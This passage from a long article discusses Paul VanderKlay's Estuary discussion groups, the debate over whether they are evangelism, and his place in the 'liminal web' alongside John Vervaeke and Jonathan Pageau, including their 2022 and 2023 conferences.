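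All three still meet on church property, and Estuary's leaders disagree about whether that is best. Some prefer the atmosphere of a bar or restaurant, while others like church rooms because they cost little and because meeting there expresses the view that churches ought to sponsor such conversations. VanderKlay has said he would love every church to have an Estuary. He compares it to Alcoholics Anonymous and other groups that churches have long hosted without turning them into worship services.

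CrossPoint Church in Chino has since adapted the format for its own members. *CP Estuary* invites them to discuss difficult questions with people who "share a foundational faith". The group uses the same protocol as the public one and meets in the same music room on different Tuesdays. This should suit the guide's first kind of guest, the churchgoer with questions that seldom come up at church. But everyone in the group shares a faith, while VanderKlay's estuary metaphor depends on two kinds of water mixing.

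### Is Estuary evangelism?

In its notice for the Grand Rapids morning, Resonate promoted Estuary as a way for pastors to meet seekers who are "still in the early stages of making up their minds" about God and the church. At St. Luke's, by contrast, the organisers assure guests that nobody is trying to convince them of anything, and a "No recruiting" ground rule bans both campaigning and converting. A guest who read both descriptions could fairly ask whether the pastors had come to recruit.

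VanderKlay told Vervaeke that he sees Estuary as "the mission of the church" but has never tried to place it within the church, even when it meets in a church building. He said it belongs "next to the church" because churches need both order and a productive area at their boundary. Lon Wagner, CrossPoint's pastor of discipleship, similarly described Estuary to The Banner as "a ministry of the church, but not for the church". On this view, a congregation offers the room and the hosts as a service to other people and doesn't expect new members in return.

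The boundary is useful in practice in the CRC. VanderKlay told Sherven that universities and politics, once places for free exploration, had acquired a political correctness that "looks absolutely theological", and that church had ironically become somewhere people could speak freely. That description is generous to the CRC, given what its officebearers must sign and the limits synod put on dissent in 2024. VanderKlay conceded in the same interview that people worry about saying something "theologically wrong" in church. Estuary guests sign nothing, so a group alongside the church can allow questions that may not be welcome at a Bible study.

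He also expected outsiders to see that church people "aren't just a bunch of automatons" repeating what their pastors tell them, and that they have the same questions as everybody else. This hope about how non-Christians will come to see Christians is hard to separate from evangelism in a broad sense. The groups' guide suggests a similar aim. It divides guests by their relationship to church and describes the second kind as not ready to connect with one, which leaves open that they might be later.

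The protocol is poorly suited to converting people quickly, because the group chooses the topic and the host has to listen. VanderKlay and Vandonk told The Banner that discussions they had joined usually turned to spiritual or religious matters. But the organisers who cap their groups at eight list trauma, homelessness, AI, religion and love among past topics, and joke that God appears only "on rare occasions". The founders probably attract guests who know them as pastors and want to talk about faith. The same rules can also serve purposes with little connection to church. *Magic City Estuary*, a group on Meetup, for instance, promises conversation across political, religious and economic divisions "without imposing or defending against agendas or dogma".

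VanderKlay told Pageau that Estuary "always has two prongs". He would love people to form groups and commit to them, but he also wants to admonish churches and ask why nobody thinks of them as a good place for such conversations. He made the same complaint to The Banner, saying that churches are "too insular" and too often don't know what the people around them think and feel. If he is right, an Estuary group that brought no one to faith could still help a church by letting its members hear what their neighbours think.

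It seems fair to call Estuary a form of hospitality. Its founders hope that some guests will move towards the church, but its rules keep hosts from pushing them. Guests may still object to that hope, and they are best protected when hosts are open about it, as VanderKlay and Vandonk have been in public interviews and notices.

It is unknown whether guests go on to join churches. VanderKlay told Pageau that some people had "found their way into the church", but he was talking about viewers of Pageau's work on Christian symbolism. Vandonk's favourite example is a 2023 meeting where an atheist, a few Christians, a Muslim and a Jew took part in one conversation. It shows that the groups can bring different people together, but he didn't say what any of them did afterwards. Neither man has said how many guests joined a church, and a useful count would also include those who left one. The first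 kind of guest in the guide already belongs to a congregation and is having doubts. A good Estuary might give such a person a reason to stay, or enough company to make leaving easier.

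## Collaborators and the liminal web

VanderKlay's channel is one of a group whose hosts appear in each other's videos and share much of their audience. In November 2021 the writer Joe Lightfoot, who felt he had "unofficially joined" a wider circle of this kind, named it the liminal web in an online essay. He updated the essay in April 2023.

### Lightfoot's map

Lightfoot used "liminal web" to mean "a collection of thinkers, writers, theorists, podcasters, videographers and community builders" with overlapping perspectives, as quoted by Second Renaissance, a website about the same circle. He also included their audiences. "Liminal" describes something at a threshold or on both sides of one. He chose the word because he thought everyone involved was helping a new culture emerge while caring for the old one in its last days.

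JonahW says in a later forum essay, *The Liminal Web*, that the network emerged between 2015 and 2020 around a handful of podcasts and YouTube channels, including Future Thinkers, Emerge, The Jim Rutt Show, The Stoa and Rebel Wisdom. Lightfoot's map also included practices such as circling, a group exercise in which people talk about what is happening between them as it happens. Estuary meetings are milder than these exercises but also use rules to help strangers talk frankly.

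Lightfoot admitted that the network had no firm edges. His rough test was that you have joined once at least thirty percent of the intellectual media you consume comes from it. But the test works only if we already know which channels belong to the network, and Second Renaissance's catalogue entry, *The Liminal Web*, lists the essay's criteria for inclusion as "Not found". Many of the people concerned don't want a firmer definition. According to JonahW, they have often felt like outsiders and are wary of joining anything. Lightfoot, Peter Limberg and others held a "death ritual" for the liminal web, hoping that it would live on as something nobody could pin down.

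VanderKlay is an awkward fit for the liminal web. JonahW's account doesn't mention him and quotes Lightfoot describing the network as spiritual but "neither new age nor traditionally religious". A minister who has signed three Reformed confessions is traditionally religious by any ordinary standard. The case for including him rests on his associates, above all Vervaeke, whose video series JonahW counts as part of the network. In their conversation in the spring of 2022, VanderKlay placed himself and Vervaeke in "these liminal spaces", but he was talking about pastors and professors whose work had moved partly online, not claiming to belong to Lightfoot's network.

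VanderKlay's audience calls its part of the internet "this little corner", or TLC. The Symbolic World's notice for a 2023 conference, *Estuary Chino 2023 event with Jonathan Pageau, John Vervaeke, and Paul VanderKlay*, spells out the name in full. It credits part of the sponsorship to the local "Estuary Project", which it distinguishes from "Estuary, Inc. which, as far as we know, does not exist".

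### John Vervaeke and the meaning crisis

VanderKlay told Sherven that he, Vervaeke and Pageau began talking "sort of downstream" of Jordan Peterson. Vervaeke was Peterson's colleague at the University of Toronto, Pageau was his friend, and VanderKlay was commenting on his lectures.

Vervaeke has taught at the University of Toronto since 1994. His best-known work is *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a YouTube lecture series. In a 2023 podcast interview with Theos, *John Vervaeke on Fundamentalism Trauma, and Embodying Wisdom*, he talked about the fundamentalist Christianity he grew up in and later left.

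Vervaeke explained one source of the meaning crisis on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025). People meet some needs by having something, and others only by becoming someone, for example by growing up or learning to love. Vervaeke thinks modern culture keeps offering people things to have when they need to become someone, such as a car in place of maturity or sex in place of love. He calls this "modal confusion". He counts ideology among the substitutes, because people can collect propositions when they need to change. This may also be a risk for churches that spend years arguing over the wording of their beliefs.

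Vervaeke and VanderKlay are about the same age, and both found late in their careers that the internet had given them a larger audience than their institutions had. In the 2022 conversation, which Petersonsphere preserves, Vervaeke estimated that he had taught at most 30,000 students, while hundreds of thousands of people had found the lecture series important. On the university's annual report form, the series fit only in a minor category for extras. VanderKlay posts a rough draft of each Sunday's sermon on Saturday. He said that one or two thousand people had seen the latest draft before 50 to 100 saw the sermon.

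VanderKlay and Vervaeke disagree about whether Christianity can still provide the sets of practices that Vervaeke thinks people need. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 170*, Vervaeke argues that these practices must change individuals, communities and whole cultures together, and he grants that only religions have done this reliably. But he thinks the old religions are "no longer viable" for many people because they depend on a "two worlds mythology", which he can't reconcile with the best science and philosophy, so he wants "a religion that's not a religion". VanderKlay's Christianity relies on belief in a supernatural world. He rereads C.S. Lewis's defence of the supernatural to keep his own faith, and his church teaches that God acts in the world from beyond it.

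VanderKlay and Vervaeke disagree about whether the practices can survive without the belief. Vervaeke's position appeals to people who find the belief impossible, but he has to show that newly designed practices can hold people together for generations, as churches have. VanderKlay can point to the churches, though his own congregation and denomination have been shrinking, which is part of Vervaeke's case. Interviewers have pressed VanderKlay on his relationship with Vervaeke. The topics listed for the Lucas Vos Podcast episode *Paul VanderKlay Staying Grounded as a Leader* include Christianity's exclusivity, Vervaeke's practices and "trusting John Vervaeke".

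VanderKlay and Vervaeke seem to have trusted each other easily in private. They had spoken before their 2022 talk, since VanderKlay introduced Vervaeke as "no stranger to the channel" and Vervaeke said how much he had missed him. Vervaeke compared his own visits to new online communities to missionary work, and quickly added that he didn't mean it as an insult.

### Jonathan Pageau and symbolism

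Pageau studied painting in Montreal in the late 1990s, soon lost patience with contemporary art, and discovered icons while exploring Christianity. He has carved objects for Orthodox worship since 2003, with commissions from churches and clergy on three continents. His videos explain the symbolism of Bible stories, fairy tales and rituals. He tries to show that the old images still describe how the world fits together, whereas Vervaeke asks what religious practices do to the mind.

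VanderKlay and Pageau's earliest firmly dated joint appearance is an episode on Peterson and contemporary Christianity from Pageau's podcast, which Podm8 lists under 2 January 2019. They had probably talked before. In Peterson Sphere's *With Paul Vanderklay Angels, Demons and The City of God*, an undated conversation, VanderKlay says he invited Pageau because of "all the Sam Harris talk", and Peterson's public debates with Harris took place in 2018. Pageau replies that it is great to talk "again". Before the 2022 conference in Thunder Bay, they discussed how people build communities and what authority a church should have. On 20 April 2023, Pageau's podcast released The Symbolic World's *John Vervaeke and Paul VanderKlay* (2023), in which Pageau, Vervaeke and VanderKlay talk for a little over an hour.

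The plainest disagreement between Pageau and VanderKlay is over religious images, on which their churches differ. Orthodox Christians like Pageau venerate icons, and he makes them for a living. The Heidelberg Catechism, which binds VanderKlay as a CRC minister, rejects images in churches even as teaching aids for the unlearned, and says that God wants his people taught by preaching. The two men have presented these differing views side by side, as the programmes of both conferences show.

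### Thunder Bay and Chino

Consciousness and Conscience ran from 15 to 18 September 2022 in Thunder Bay, in northern Ontario. Its host, Urban Abbey, is a Christian community that serves free daily meals and offers emergency shelter. The event's programme listed four speakers: VanderKlay, Vervaeke, Pageau and Richard Maundrell, a philosopher at Lakehead University who works on consciousness and the definition of brain death.

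The talks had different starting points. Vervaeke planned to argue that explaining what consciousness is requires explaining what it does, because much intelligent behaviour happens without it. Maundrell's subject was naturalism, the view that only the world science can describe exists, and he asked whether people could live meaningfully if they had to find their purpose in themselves. Pageau proposed to treat attention as a desire for the good, drawing on Plato, Dante and the Gospel of John.

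After the talks, speakers met in pairs to develop each other's ideas, a process the organisers called "dialogos", while the audience sent in questions through an app. The round tables had three chairs on stage, for a speaker, a moderator and any participant who wanted to join. On Sunday the conference turned to practice. VanderKlay was to preach at Urban Abbey's service, Pageau to teach a seminar on icons and their veneration, and Vervaeke to lead a meditation.

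In Peterson Sphere's *Consciousness Unconsciousness Dead Matter*, a participant named Mark praised the organiser and said VanderKlay had streamed from the event. He also thought the speakers had failed to distinguish the unconscious from dead matter when they discussed consciousness.

The Quest for a Spiritual Home followed from 18 to 21 May 2023 at CrossPoint Church in Chino, California. The organisers capped attendance at 325, charged $219 or $269, and offered "paintball for Jesus" to the first hundred people who wanted it. John Vandonk took the fourth speaker's place, and conversation sessions used a modified Estuary protocol. VanderKlay spoke first, followed by Pageau's *My Most Anti-Symbolic Talk* (2023). In *Cultivating a Map to Your Spiritual Home*, Vervaeke approached home through cognitive science, as a range to belong to, a base to navigate from and a hearth to grow up around. He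 and Pageau also discussed death, sacrifice and resurrection, and how people imagine the future. The Sunday plan repeated the Thunder Bay pattern, with a 7 a.m. meditation, a sermon by VanderKlay, and buses to an Orthodox church where Pageau would explain the icons.

Moises Pacheco, pastor of Grace in Garfield, a CRC congregation in Chicago, gave his impressions to The Banner in *What Is 'Estuary' All About, and Is It Coming to a Church*. He thought it important that two Protestants, an Orthodox artist and a non-Christian scientist could talk about a spiritual home and see "similar things". He knew people could watch many of the talks online, but thought being there made other things possible. One evening he ended up singing an old Protestant hymn on stage beside a Sikh, who seemed to know it better than he did.

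Pacheco was a sympathetic witness from VanderKlay's denomination. The hymn is better evidence of goodwill than of agreement. VanderKlay noticed that the audience "tended to be younger men and older women", so it was probably more diverse in belief than in demographics.

### Is VanderKlay a hub?

People in the little corner tend to put VanderKlay near its centre. The notes to Yours Truly Podcast's *The Digital Game* (2025), a conversation between Christian Baxter and Luke Thompson, trace the corner to Peterson and "the Estuary culture created by Paul Vanderklay".

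VanderKlay acts as a hub by helping viewers of one channel find the others. When he comments on a video, his audience has a reason to watch the original. Pod Engine lists an episode in which he explains Vervaeke's idea of the sacred with Pageau's help. The notes to VanderKlay (2025), *The Evangelical To Metagelical Pipeline*, link to three videos by other people, including one in which Pageau debates metaphorical truth with an atheist YouTuber. He also compared the strengths and weaknesses of Peterson's, Vervaeke's and Pageau's approaches for another host's audience, on Theories of Everything's *Paul Vanderklay on Peterson, Vervaeke, and why Sam Harris is wrong*. His viewers can discuss these videos on Bridges of Meaning or in an Estuary group.

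It is harder to establish whether the network depends on him. He is not its biggest name, but someone less well known can still be a hub. In 2022 Vervaeke hoped the corner would become a "small world network", a term from network science for tight clusters joined by a few links, so that anyone can reach anyone else in a few steps. VanderKlay would be central in this sense if his departure left the clusters much further apart.

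The best-known people probably didn't need VanderKlay to meet one another. Vervaeke and Pageau each had their own connection to Peterson and could have met through him. VanderKlay may matter more to people with small channels or none, because his rando conversations introduce them to an audience that would not otherwise hear of them. Counting how often the channels host and link to one another, and how many commenters they share, would test this better than his friends' accounts do.

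The Chino conference offers some evidence, beyond impressions, of the three channels' combined pull. Pageau's website carried a notice, and his podcast released the conversation among the three men a month beforehand as a "warmup", although Vandonk said nobody had advertised the event. The channels served as the advertising and drew people who had to travel, including Paul Mitchell, a physiotherapist who came from Saskatchewan. This evidence can't separate VanderKlay's pull from that of the other two channels.

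Father Eric, a Catholic priest who streams on Sunday nights and went to Thunder Bay, offers the most careful criticism of the corner. In Peterson Sphere's *Open Mic*, an undated broadcast, he borrows a distinction from Thomas Aquinas. We connect a doctor, a medicine and a dog's wet nose with health, but they don't form one thing or pursue one goal. A father and a bishop, however, repeat the same pattern of care at different levels. He thinks the corner is like the first group. Peterson rescued some members from despair, while others, including Father Eric, found him intellectually interesting. Some were glad when Peterson turned to politics, and others hated it. The corner has no head, boundaries or structure, so Father Eric calls it an "aggregate of many different parts with no intrinsic telos", or purpose. He proposed renaming it the Peterson Sphere.

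One of his guests answered that the way to make the corner real was to do something, and described a mental health project in Los Angeles for which he had raised at least $1,000. Father Eric agreed that this was a goal, but one man's rather than the corner's. Another guest, Christian, argued that anyone asked to name the corner's members would name several of the people on the call, including a man who insisted he didn't want to belong.

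In the same broadcast, the man with the mental health project made a sharper complaint about who is welcome. He said that some people wanted the corner to be Christian, and "I'm not Christian. And I'm not going to be Christian." VanderKlay's long friendship with Vervaeke is evidence against his sharing that wish, but it doesn't show what all his viewers want.

Others object to the language. In Peterson Sphere's *We Think We Want “Self Improvement”, but This Is What We Need*, VanderKlay tells Pageau about a British critic named Nate who dismisses such talk as "just gibberish". VanderKlay responds by trying to put it into words for the people he preaches to, some of whom never went to college. The wider liminal web has harsher critics. Syscoi's *updated*, a blogger's response to Lightfoot, found much of his list shallow or insincere and some of it dangerous, though the blogger conceded that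 jealousy might play a part. The blogger preferred "grounded practitioners" who live by what they teach and came by their traditions honestly. VanderKlay, as the pastor of a small church with a sixteenth-century catechism, has a better claim to that description than most.
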